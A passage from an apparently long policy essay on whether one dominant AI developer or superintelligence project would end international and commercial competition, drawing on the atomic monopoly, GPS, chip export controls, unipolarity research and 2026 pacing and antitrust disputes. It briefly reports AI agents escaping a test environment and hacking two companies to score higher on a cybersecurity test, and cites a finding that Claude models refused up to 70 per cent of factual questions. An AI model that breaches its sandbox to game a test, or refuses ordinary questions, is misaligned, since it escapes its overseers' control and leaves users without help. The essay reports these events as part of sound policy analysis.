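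Some of these obstacles would be smaller for a developer of superintelligence. Building an atomic bomb took months of work in enormous factories, whereas a developer can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow. The developer might also find a rival's laboratories more easily than the CIA found Stalin's reactor. But a better model would not make a government more willing to start a war, and a government that thinks its rival is four years from success has little reason to start one now.

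In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks the leaders of any American government project to plan from the outset how they would use a decisive advantage. The plan should avoid violence, leave adversaries their sovereignty and not provoke retaliation. She warns that this may be impossible and thinks the project should turn to diplomacy if it is. American leaders had four years to find such a plan for the atomic bomb, and the best they produced was the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected.

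### How the monopoly turned a partner into a nuclear power

Britain had begun work on an atomic bomb before the United States made a serious effort. In 1943 it put its own project aside and joined the American one as a junior partner, as the historian Holloway describes. Churchill and Roosevelt signed an agreement in Quebec that August that neither country would use the bomb against anyone without the other's consent. A second agreement, in September 1944, promised full cooperation after the war.

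Congress did not know about these promises. In 1946 it passed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August. The Act barred American officials from sharing information about nuclear weapons with any other country, including Britain. The arrest that spring of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had passed secrets to the Soviet Union, had strengthened the case for tight control.

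In October 1946, British ministers discussed building their own atomic bomb, and two of them objected to the cost. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, answered that Britain needed one with a Union Jack on top, because he did not want any future foreign secretary to be talked to the way the American secretary of state had just talked to him. A small group of ministers approved the project in January 1947, and Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952.

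The Act was probably not the only cause. Many British officials already thought a great power should have the bomb, and some feared that the United States would leave Europe to defend itself, as it had after the First World War. But the Act meant that Britain could no longer rely on a shared programme, and it showed that one vote in Congress could end a partnership agreed between two leaders. Britain then proved that it could manage without the partnership by testing a hydrogen bomb as well, which led Congress to change the law in 1958 and allowed the two countries to share weapon designs again.

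The Soviet Union had a similar experience with China. It promised in 1957 to help China build a bomb, then withdrew the offer in June 1959. China carried on alone, named the project 596 after the year and month of the Soviet letter, and tested a bomb in October 1964.

Neither Britain nor China was an enemy of the country that shut it out, at least at first. This suggests that a national AI project could face resistance from America's friends as well as its existing rivals. The eight other founders in Forethought's draft treaty are all friends of America, and some have the money and engineers to build their own laboratories. Including an ally gives it less reason to build a competing project, but it also gives spies more ways in. Fuchs, for example, came to Los Alamos as a member of the British team.

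### Satellite navigation

Satellite navigation is in some ways a harder test, because the United States lets anyone with a receiver use its military satellites, the Global Positioning System (GPS), free of charge. A country that wants only to guide ships and lorries has no financial reason to build its own system, yet there are now three other global systems.

The Soviet Union launched the first satellites of its own navigation system, GLONASS, in 1982, when GPS was still incomplete. This was ordinary Cold War competition, and it nearly ended after the Soviet economy collapsed. Russia could not afford to replace old satellites in the 1990s and let the system decay, but restored it to full strength in 2011, long after GPS had become the world standard.

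The European Union was an American ally and used GPS every day. But the American military had deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000, and it could still deny the signal to an area in a war. European governments wanted their own system, Galileo, which no foreign army would control. In 2001 the Pentagon urged them to reconsider the project, partly because Galileo's signals might interfere with the signals American forces used. The two sides agreed on compatible signals in 2004, and Galileo began offering services in 2016.

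China joined Galileo as a partner in 2003, but the Europeans kept their encrypted service for themselves. China went on to expand BeiDou, which had started as a regional system, into a global one, completed in 2020. India also built a regional system, which Indian accounts often trace to the 1999 Kargil war with Pakistan, when the United States reportedly refused India GPS data.

The GPS monopoly was cheap and generous, but others still built substitutes because they cared more about the military risk of depending on it than about the expense of building their own. It may have delayed them, though. Galileo offered its first services 25 years after GPS proved itself in the 1991 Gulf War, a much longer gap than the atomic monopoly lasted. The duplication has also done little harm. Most new phones use several systems at once, and no country has gone to war over them. But unlike a competing navigation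 system, a competing superintelligence may endanger those who do not use it.

### The American lead in AI

Nobody has a monopoly on frontier AI, so the relevant precedents are earlier leads rather than monopolies. Segal counts 40 notable AI models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. China trains close to half of the world's best AI researchers, though the United States attracts the most talented of them.

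These counts do not measure the gap in time, which is what matters for a pause or a disarming strike. One well-known case suggests that the gap can be short. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that works through problems step by step before it answers. Four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and reported that it did about as well as o1 in mathematics and programming. But this is a single case, DeepSeek chose the tests, and OpenAI presumably had better unreleased models.

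AI developers that are behind have advantages that the Soviet Union lacked when it was developing an atomic bomb. Stalin's spies had to steal the bomb's design in pieces, but DeepSeek let anyone download R1. Developers that keep their models closed still sell access to them, and a competitor can train its own model on the answers it gets. A thief who copies a model's weights gets a finished product, not just a design. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing weights.

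States that fall behind are likely to try to copy or steal the leader's technology. CNAS, an American think tank, publicly recommends that Washington prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. It would be surprising if nobody in Beijing had thought of doing the same.

### What export controls have done

The United States has tried to lengthen its lead by limiting China's access to chips. In October 2022 the Commerce Department stopped companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia then designed a slower chip, the H800, to stay within the rules. DeepSeek reported training the base model for R1 on about 2,000 of them. By the time R1 came out, the Commerce Department had banned sales of the H800 to China.

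China lags much further behind in chips than in models. In August 2023, China's Huawei released a phone whose main chip was made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, using a process that Taiwan's TSMC had offered five years earlier. To make much better chips in large numbers, SMIC would need machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and the Dutch government does not let ASML sell them to China.

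The controls therefore seem to limit China's computing power more than the quality of its models. Segal reports a five-to-one American advantage in chip clusters for May 2025. If the computing power behind the best models grew fourfold each year, that advantage would equal a lead of roughly 14 months. But the figure compares whole countries, not individual laboratories, and a laboratory that copies methods needs less computing power than the one that had to find them. Nobody can say how far behind China would be without the controls.

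It is also hard to tell how much the controls have added to China's efforts to make its own chips. Beijing set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014, eight years before the controls, so it already wanted independence. But the controls changed demand. Chinese internet companies had preferred Nvidia's chips, and a domestic chipmaker struggles to improve without customers. Once those companies could not count on buying from Nvidia, they had a reason to buy from Huawei. By 2025 Chinese regulators were reportedly telling companies to avoid some of the chips that Washington still allowed them to buy. This resembles Britain's decision of 1947, though Britain had been a partner and China was already a rival.

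In *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023), an exchange in the journal *Foreign Affairs*, a critic of the view that America is still the only great power argues that a country needs only enough "good enough" technology to influence major decisions. China had almost no computer industry in the late 1980s and is now a major producer of chips, which by this argument need not be the best. The argument seems right for deterring an attack or running an economy, but it would be wrong about superintelligence if a slightly better system could defeat a slightly worse one every time.

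### Whether self-improving AI would be different

Unlike atomic bombs, AI systems can help design their successors. They already write code and run experiments for the laboratories that build them, and if each generation speeds up work on the next, the leader's advantage could help it pull further ahead. Segal thinks that in this case the middle powers, such as India, Japan and the European Union, would never catch up.

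Laboratories have so far shown that AI can do part of the research. That is not yet a self-sustaining loop, because the remaining part limits the overall speed. If AI does 80 per cent of the research instantly, and people and slow experiments still need as long as before for the other 20 per cent, research goes five times as fast. If AI does 99 per cent, it goes a hundred times as fast. A laboratory that reports how much of its code AI writes therefore leaves out the more important number, which is how long everything else takes. Large experiments may be the last thing to speed up, since they need computing power as well as ideas.

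Even a very fast loop would not make the lead permanent by itself. Faster research can make a six-month lead worth years of progress at the old pace. But when the follower reaches the same point, its research speeds up too, and the lead stays at six months unless the leader speeds up again. To end the competition, the leader would have to stop the follower, and the United States did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb during its four years of atomic monopoly.

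However, the leader might keep speeding up until its six-month lead amounted to a century of progress, and it might then be able to stop others easily and without bloodshed. The history of the bomb and of GPS doesn't rule that out. It supports only the narrower expectation that a lead tends to end when the leader relies on secrecy, export bans or generosity and leaves its competitors free to work.

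### Two forecasts for a world with one great power

We can learn less about peace from the atomic monopoly, because the Soviet army balanced the American bomb. International relations scholars mostly use "unipolarity" for the period after the Cold War. They disagreed early on about how long unipolarity would last and whether it would be peaceful.

In the 1990s most scholars of international politics expected American dominance to be short. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the standard reasons in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, a 2000 article that calls unipolarity the least durable arrangement of international politics. He argued that a dominant state takes on too many tasks abroad and weakens itself. Even if it behaves with restraint, weaker states worry about how it will behave later, so they build up their own strength or ally with one another. This is called balancing,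 and Waltz thought states had done it to every European ruler who tried to dominate the continent, from Charles V to Hitler.

Waltz admitted that he could not use his theory to predict when other countries would balance against the United States. He argued that balancing was slow after 1991 because no other great powers remained, whereas several had remained after Napoleon's defeat. He named the European Union, China, Japan and eventually Russia as candidates, but thought the Europeans lacked the will to act together. One European diplomat had told another scholar that Europeans could accept American leadership but not leadership by one of their own countries. A distant leader may be easier to tolerate than a neighbour, which could help the United States with some countries but not with others.

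Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that unipolarity would be both lasting and peaceful. He thought the American advantage was so large that no state could challenge the United States for decades. That advantage removes what he considered the worst cause of war in earlier centuries, a contest between great powers for leadership of the whole system. It also calms quarrels among other states, since everyone can tell who will win once the United States takes a side. Most states therefore do better by siding with it than by opposing it. Wohlforth thought the main threat to this order was that the United States might lose interest in the rest of the world.

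This is the best available case for thinking that rivalry would fade under a dominant developer. It only requires the others to conclude that competing is hopeless, even if they dislike the leader and it disarms no one.

The forecasts are difficult to score, partly because Waltz gave no date, so only a unipolar world that never ended could have refuted him. Layne, a realist like Waltz, later recalled that both of them had predicted a quick return to a world of several great powers, and they were wrong about the speed. China has since grown strong enough that scholars argue over whether unipolarity has ended. If it has, it lasted perhaps 25 or 30 years, which Waltz could call a blink of an eye and Wohlforth could call the several decades he had predicted.

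### Counting the years at war

Nuno Monteiro, a political scientist at Yale, accepted that unipolarity might last but denied that it was peaceful. In *Unrest Assured*, published at the end of 2011, he counted how often great powers had been at war since 1816. His unit was the great-power year, so a year with six great powers counts as six. He classed eight states as great powers at various times up to 1945, two from 1946 to 1989, and only the United States from 1990.

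| | 1816–1945: several great powers | 1946–1989: two | 1990–2011: one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Of these, years at war | 143 | 14 | 13 |
| Share of years at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Wars per great-power year | 4.2% | 3.4% | 18.2% |

The four wars in the last column are Kuwait in 1991, Kosovo in 1999, Afghanistan from 2001 and Iraq from 2003. On these figures a lone great power spends more than three times as much of its time at war as great powers did in either earlier period.

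But the last column describes one country for 22 years, and eleven of its thirteen years at war followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. The column would look very different if al-Qaeda had failed that day. Monteiro says the period is too short to test his theory.

The figures also depend on when a war is considered over. Wohlforth (2012), in *Review of Unrest Assured*, points out that Iraq and Afghanistan soon had new governments, which the United States then helped against insurgents. If each of these wars is taken to end in the year the old government fell, the United States was at war in four of 22 years, or 18 per cent, the same share as from 1816 to 1945.

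The middle column seems to follow a different rule. About 13 of its 14 years are American fighting in Korea and Vietnam, so it must leave out the Soviet Union's decade of war in Afghanistan, presumably because Soviet troops were officially helping the Afghan government. Adding those ten years would raise the period's share from 16 to 27 per cent. Monteiro also uses a list of wars between states, which omits most of the colonial wars European powers fought in the nineteenth century.

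The comparison also depends on the unit. Wars per great-power year measure how warlike a typical great power was, while wars per calendar year measure how often such wars broke out anywhere. Per calendar year, they were most frequent when there were several great powers, with 33 wars in the 130 years up to 1945, or about one every four years. There was one every five and a half years when there was a single great power, and one every fifteen years when there were two.

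Wohlforth prefers to measure peace by deaths. He thinks that by almost any measure except Monteiro's, including a person's chance of dying in organised violence, the years after 1990 were the most peaceful since the modern system of states took shape in the seventeenth century. He calls Monteiro's measure a convoluted way of saying "Iraq and Afghanistan". Monteiro had already accepted that wars might have become less deadly, but thought it hard to tell how much of that was due to the number of great powers, since the United States had also built an army designed to keep casualties low.

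A later statistical study supports the narrower part of Monteiro's claim. In *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention*, Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft (2025) found that American interventions became significantly more frequent after 1990, even after accounting for the effect of earlier ones. They add that conflict worldwide may not have become more frequent. Dominance seems to have made the United States fight more often, but to have had much less effect on other countries.

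### Great powers and weak states

Wohlforth and Monteiro agree that unipolarity rules out war between great powers. This is partly true by definition, since such a war needs at least two great powers. It is also hard to credit unipolarity with a peace that began before it. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided open war for more than forty years while both were great powers, most likely because each had nuclear weapons.

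They disagree about weaker states. Monteiro divides these into major powers, which can deter even the strongest state, and minor powers, which cannot. In practice the major powers are those with nuclear weapons. Because their survival is secure, they can get along with the leader. Most minor powers get along with it too, but a few are in a dispute with one of its allies or have a regime it dislikes. When there were two great powers, such a state could seek protection from the other. Under unipolarity nobody can protect it, and it cannot be sure what the leader will do in the future, so it tries to get nuclear weapons. The leader wants to prevent this and may attack before the weapons are ready.

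After the Gulf War, Saddam Hussein's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, lamented, "We don't have a patron anymore." In 1999 Serbia hoped that Russia would help it against NATO, but Russia eventually pressed it to give in. In 2003, two weeks after American troops took Baghdad, North Korean officials told the Americans that North Korea already had nuclear weapons. Monteiro thinks they had learned from Iraq's example, though North Korea had been working towards a bomb for decades and would probably have wanted one anyway.

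The leader can avoid these wars by withdrawing from other regions, but Monteiro expects the states there to fight one another instead. His one example of a war between major powers under unipolarity is the Kargil war, which began while the United States was bombing Serbia. He concedes that Pakistan had made its plans years earlier and that the timing may be a coincidence.

In AI, the country without a patron would be one that the dominant developer had cut off. Today a government that loses access to American models can use Chinese ones, often for free. If there were only one developer, that government would have to submit, do without, or build its own models in secret, which the developer would have a reason to stop. This resembles Monteiro's path to war, except that the dispute would be over an AI laboratory instead of a nuclear reactor.

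In his later book *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, Monteiro adds that the United States can preserve its military dominance only if it stays engaged abroad and accommodates the economic growth of its main competitors, above all China. A rising state that can get rich in peace has less reason to challenge the leader militarily. If AI becomes a main source of growth, export controls on AI chips are hard to reconcile with this advice, because they would restrict China's ability to grow.

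### How much a great power resembles a dominant developer

Monteiro says his theory applies only while the world remains anarchic. A unipolar world is still anarchic because the strongest state cannot control what all the others do. If it ever could, it would be what he calls a hegemon. He says a state that could destroy every other country's nuclear weapons in a first strike might turn anarchy into hegemony, though he thought this unlikely.

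Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make that first strike possible. The record since 1990 is therefore a poor guide to a developer with a decisive strategic advantage. Throughout that period, American leaders had to plan around the ability of China, Russia and North Korea to deter an American invasion, but a developer that had disarmed those countries would not have to.

The historical record is a much better guide if Fearon is right that AGI would leave nuclear deterrence standing. The dominant developer would then be a stronger version of the United States in the 1990s, rich and well armed but unable to conquer a nuclear power. It could expect little trouble from the major powers and frequent trouble from weak states that wanted a deterrent. Fearon also expects trouble that the United States mostly escaped in the 1990s. In his contribution to the collection by Kreps and colleagues,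 he argues that AGI could help small groups make biological, chemical and radiological weapons, and undermine whole societies with mass subversion. Deterrence works badly against such groups because they control no territory.

A developer might also start as a leading power and later become a hegemon. During the transition, every state without a deterrent would know that its last chance to get one was running out, and states that had one would know that it might soon stop working. Between 1990 and 2011, the major powers could accept American dominance because it did not threaten their survival. They would have much less reason to accept a developer's dominance if they could see that it was going to threaten their survival.

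## Whether commercial competition would end with one firm

One company could come to dominate frontier AI by winning customers, without government help. Whether its competitors could catch up would depend on how much it costs to build a leading model and whether the people who know how to build one were willing to work for the dominant company.

### Why the market might shrink to a few firms

Training a leading model costs far more than serving one more customer. Suppose training costs $10 billion a year, serving a customer costs $20 a year, and 500 million people want the service. One company could spread the training cost over all of them, for a total of $40 per customer. Two companies of equal size would each pay for their own training, for a total of $60 per customer. At a price of $50, the single company would make a profit, but each of the two would lose money. Economists call a market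 that one firm can supply more cheaply than several a natural monopoly.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argue that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly. The same model can write code, translate and answer medical questions, so its developer can sell it to many industries. They expect intense competition among less capable models, which cost much less to train. They want antitrust authorities to stop a leading developer from taking over the businesses that use its model, and regulators to set standards for quality and safety, since a monopolist's customers have no competitor to switch to. In their 2024 working paper, *Concentrating Intelligence*, they describe competition among leading developers as fierce but think economies of scale may concentrate the market later.

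The shortage of chips also helps the leading developer. Companies order chips and build data centres long before they know what a model will earn, which favours the company with the most revenue or the richest backer.

A popular model also gives its developer more examples of what users want, which can improve the next model and attract more users. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) includes a simulation of this loop, in which a market with several firms becomes a monopoly once the feedback is strong enough. The simulation doesn't measure how strong the feedback is in today's market.

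AI that helps build AI could create a faster feedback loop. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build AI. A company can use its best model in its own laboratory before selling it, so competitors who buy access get the same help later.

But the number of firms also depends on how much customers will pay. In the example above, five equal companies would each spend $120 per customer, so all five could survive if customers would pay $200. Serving AI customers also costs more than serving users of ordinary software, because every answer uses chip time, and a model that reasons for an hour uses a lot of it. The more of its budget a company spends on answers rather than training, the less it saves by being the only firm.

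Even a company with nearly all the customers may have little power over them. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's argument that concentration alone is not a reliable measure of market power, because a firm may have won its large share by being efficient. A company with 90 per cent of the market could not raise its prices much if a competitor had a model nearly as good.

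### How often the lead changes

Competitors have stayed close. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of more than 50 tests into a single index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to lead the index between then and June 2026. Half of them held the lead for about seven weeks or less.

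The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says the lead changed hands 17 times, but Epoch's data counts changes between models, and the lead passes between companies less often. OpenAI's o1-mini took the lead in September 2024 and held it for 96 days, until OpenAI's o1 overtook it and led for another 98. OpenAI therefore stayed on top for 194 days. In 2025, its o3-pro lost the lead to its own GPT-5, and the two models led for a combined 119 days.

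The index also exaggerates how much some of these changes matter. Epoch counts a new leader whenever a model beats the top score, even by less than the uncertainty in the scores. In June 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led with 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 161.0, but GPT-5.5 Pro's true score could plausibly have been from 158 to 170, so it is more accurate to call the two companies level. The index also covers few unreleased models, so a laboratory could be further ahead than its released models suggest.

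All of this turnover has been among American companies. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that the United States had developed every frontier model since 2023 and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Frequent changes in which company has the best model suggest that no firm has won yet, but they could help one firm win later. If a model leads for only seven weeks, its developer has little time to charge a high price before customers can get something similar elsewhere. Each company then has to pay for its next training run without having earned much from the last. The companies that survive may be those whose investors will wait longest for a return, rather than those with the best models.

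UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, the largest stock market debut in history. A company less than six years old can evidently raise enough money to compete at the frontier. But a newcomer would now need to raise money on a similar scale, and few could.

### Why people left to found competitors

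Several of today's competitors exist because someone did not trust the leading company at the time. In May 2015, a year after Google bought the British laboratory DeepMind, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if people were going to build AI anyway, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They and others founded OpenAI that December. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

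Another email from that lawsuit shows that the founders had the same suspicion of each other. In September 2017, while they were negotiating control of a new for-profit company, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman. He reminded Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk feared Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create. Sutskever objected that Musk's own proposal would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018.

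Anthropic's founders left OpenAI for somewhat different reasons, which reflected doubt about how a leading company would behave more than fear of OpenAI's dominance. In a 2024 interview, Amodei said that it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to pursue your own with people you trust. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes the company's purpose as building AI carefully enough that others would copy its practices, which would reduce the risk from the whole industry.

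Musk started xAI, now called SpaceXAI, in March 2023. That month he also signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training more powerful systems for six months. In April he promised a "third option" besides Google and OpenAI. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded another laboratory, Safe Superintelligence.

Founders have reasons to present their motives in a good light. According to OpenAI, Musk had wanted majority ownership and the job of chief executive, so he may have objected less to one person controlling AGI than to someone else doing so. Whatever the founders' motives, each attempt to keep AI out of the wrong hands added another company to the race. In 2026 Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things" (Euronews, 2026). He proposed sharing the technology widely so that no one would have the ring.

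A company that dominated the market would probably produce more founders of this kind, because it would employ most of the people able to compete with it. It could stop them only if they lacked the means to start a rival. They would need chips that the leader had not already bought, and investors who thought the leader could still be beaten. If AI did most of the research, they would also lose access to the leader's unreleased model, which would have contributed more to their work than any human colleague.

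### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

Competition could end voluntarily. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI worried that a race in the last stages would leave too little time for safety precautions. It said it would work out the details case by case, but that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

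OpenAI has never announced that it was applying the clause. The charter was still on its website in June 2026, but Euronews found no promise to step aside in the new principles the company published that April. OpenAI has not said whether the new principles replace the old promise.

The commitment's wording makes it easy for OpenAI never to apply it, because OpenAI would judge for itself whether another project was close to AGI and shared its values. A company that believed a competitor had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years would probably believe the same of itself, and would then deny that the competitor was going to get there first. When the lead changes every few weeks, a company that has fallen behind can always expect to be ahead again soon. The founders of several laboratories also started them because they doubted a competitor's values, so they are unlikely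 to call that competitor value-aligned now.

After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, its members briefly discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, according to Sutskever's testimony in Musk's lawsuit. Sutskever opposed the idea, and no merger took place. The talks arose from a dispute over who should run OpenAI, not from a judgement that Anthropic was about to build AGI.

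If OpenAI kept its promise, it would help concentrate the technology. In the same charter, it also promises to avoid uses of AI that unduly concentrate power. The two promises are compatible if the project OpenAI joined shared its power, but the first promise doesn't require that.

### What one firm would keep and what it would lose

People inside a single firm would still compete for computing power, promotion and control of the next model. Google's two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, competed for resources for years, until competition from OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT a few months earlier, led Google to merge them in April 2023. A firm with no outside competitor might let its teams keep competing.

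Losing an internal dispute would matter more to employees if they had no other firm to join. Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. He joined Anthropic later that month. After OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board brought him back, which it did within a week. Employees of a sole developer could resign, but they could not threaten to continue the work elsewhere.

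Outside checks would also weaken. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. Anthropic found two of OpenAI's models more willing than its own to help with misuse, and OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. A single firm could have one team look for another team's mistakes, but the same managers would decide which findings to publish.

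Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to remove some incentives for safety, and Amodei describes one of these incentives. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few of these conversations, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This incentive works only if good engineers can choose between employers.

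In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that some recruits name the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give other companies a false idea of what engineers care about. His larger objection is that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to influence its competitors, which makes them race faster. Amodei partly agrees, writing that the strategy works better for a company in the lead but that being ahead also speeds up the field.

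Engineers may prefer to work for a careful company, while customers may buy from whichever company releases its model first, so it is unclear whether competition makes AI safer overall. A single firm would face neither pressure, and the safety of its AI would depend much more on who ran the firm.

### Slowing down without merging

Competitors could also agree to slow down and remain separate, but according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), none of the laboratories wants to slow down alone. Bostrom hoped a singleton could solve this kind of coordination problem.

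In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios, Altman said that the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training and that the industry might have to pace its progress so that society could prepare.

A week later, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, counted 1,324 signatures a few days later, including those of Amodei, Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop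 the tools for pacing automated AI development. They wanted a way to coordinate later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws went further and called on the laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately.

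Amodei's September essay contained the most detailed plan. He wanted companies to keep training models but to take enough time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm it. An extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities, he thought, could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
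2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be "legally challenging" and need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones and check that they comply.

Admitting evaluators makes a common speed limit easier to trust, because a company could learn from the evaluators whether its competitors were keeping their word. Altman soon pledged that OpenAI would match the first step and admit evaluators. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller commitment than slowing down, and he did not agree to a common speed limit.

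### The antitrust obstacle

American competition law makes the second step risky. Companies that agree to improve their products more slowly, even for safety reasons, give customers less than open competition would. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for developers to stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, also identified this problem. It set out four versions, from voluntary pauses under public pressure to pauses required by law. A legal requirement would pose much less of an antitrust problem than a private agreement because the government would set the limit.

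Four consumers filed the first lawsuit in California on 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, possibly harming paying subscribers (Scripps News, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want triple damages and a court order barring the conduct.

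The plaintiffs rely on public statements and have no leaked documents. They describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew the risk and Altman's reply as evidence of intent.

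The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, but they still have to prove that the companies agreed to slow down. American courts do not infer an agreement merely because competitors behave alike, and two companies can each admit evaluators without agreeing on how fast to train their models.

Much depends on how a court would judge such an agreement. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without asking whether they did any good. They judge others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of an investigation may deter companies even from clearly beneficial cooperation. An article in Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could announce that they would judge good-faith safety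 research under the rule of reason. A pause is harder to defend than research. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead examines a coordinated and verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility, and warns that antitrust law might prevent it.

Officials have been sceptical of an exemption from antitrust law. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning established companies would use it to keep others out. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes him and Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who thinks genuine cooperation on safety is already legal. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. He also alluded to a 2014 policy that lets companies share information about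 cyberattacks. That policy covers technical warnings but may not protect an agreement about when to train or release a model.

Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, because restraint could itself concentrate the market. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that Anthropic can afford to comply with complicated rules and a ten-person start-up cannot. Rules that applied only to the largest training runs would avoid much of this problem, but they would still protect the leaders from any newcomer large enough to threaten them.

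### What the companies have done since

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House Accord calls for something similar across the industry. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic and OpenAI for making the commitment but thinks neither has given evaluators an employee's full access, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no safety incident had caused the delay. The company would also wait 14 days after training a new model before using it to research the capabilities of the next one, and was moving more than 100 employees to safety work, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

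This is the clearest case so far of a leading company slowing down without an agreement. A typical model stays in the lead for seven weeks, and the delay is almost that long, so Anthropic may miss a turn in the lead. But smaller experiments are continuing, and Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time. Anthropic had also just raised a record sum, which made a short delay easier to afford.

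Amodei does not think voluntary steps are enough. He wants Congress to require independent testing and to let regulators block the training or release of models that lack adequate safeguards. He also proposes a legal waiting period, which La Nación reports as 60 to 90 days, before a model can work on its successor without human involvement. Such a law would bind every American developer, so a careful company would no longer have to fear losing its lead to an American competitor that skipped the wait.

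Altman and Brockman replied within hours. UA.News reports that they proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Such a limit might matter a great deal later, but it would not restrict OpenAI until the company has a system near the limit. Anthropic's delay, by contrast, began at once, and Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if its safeguards are not ready in January. Each extra week would give its competitors more time to pull ahead, unless they chose to wait too.

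## Who would oppose a dominant developer

A developer with no competitors would still have opponents. Its own government might want to control it, its leaders might fight over it, foreign countries might resent depending on it, and the public might object to what it did to their jobs and towns. AI developers already face all of this opposition, so the question is what would change if there were only one developer.

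### The developer and its own government

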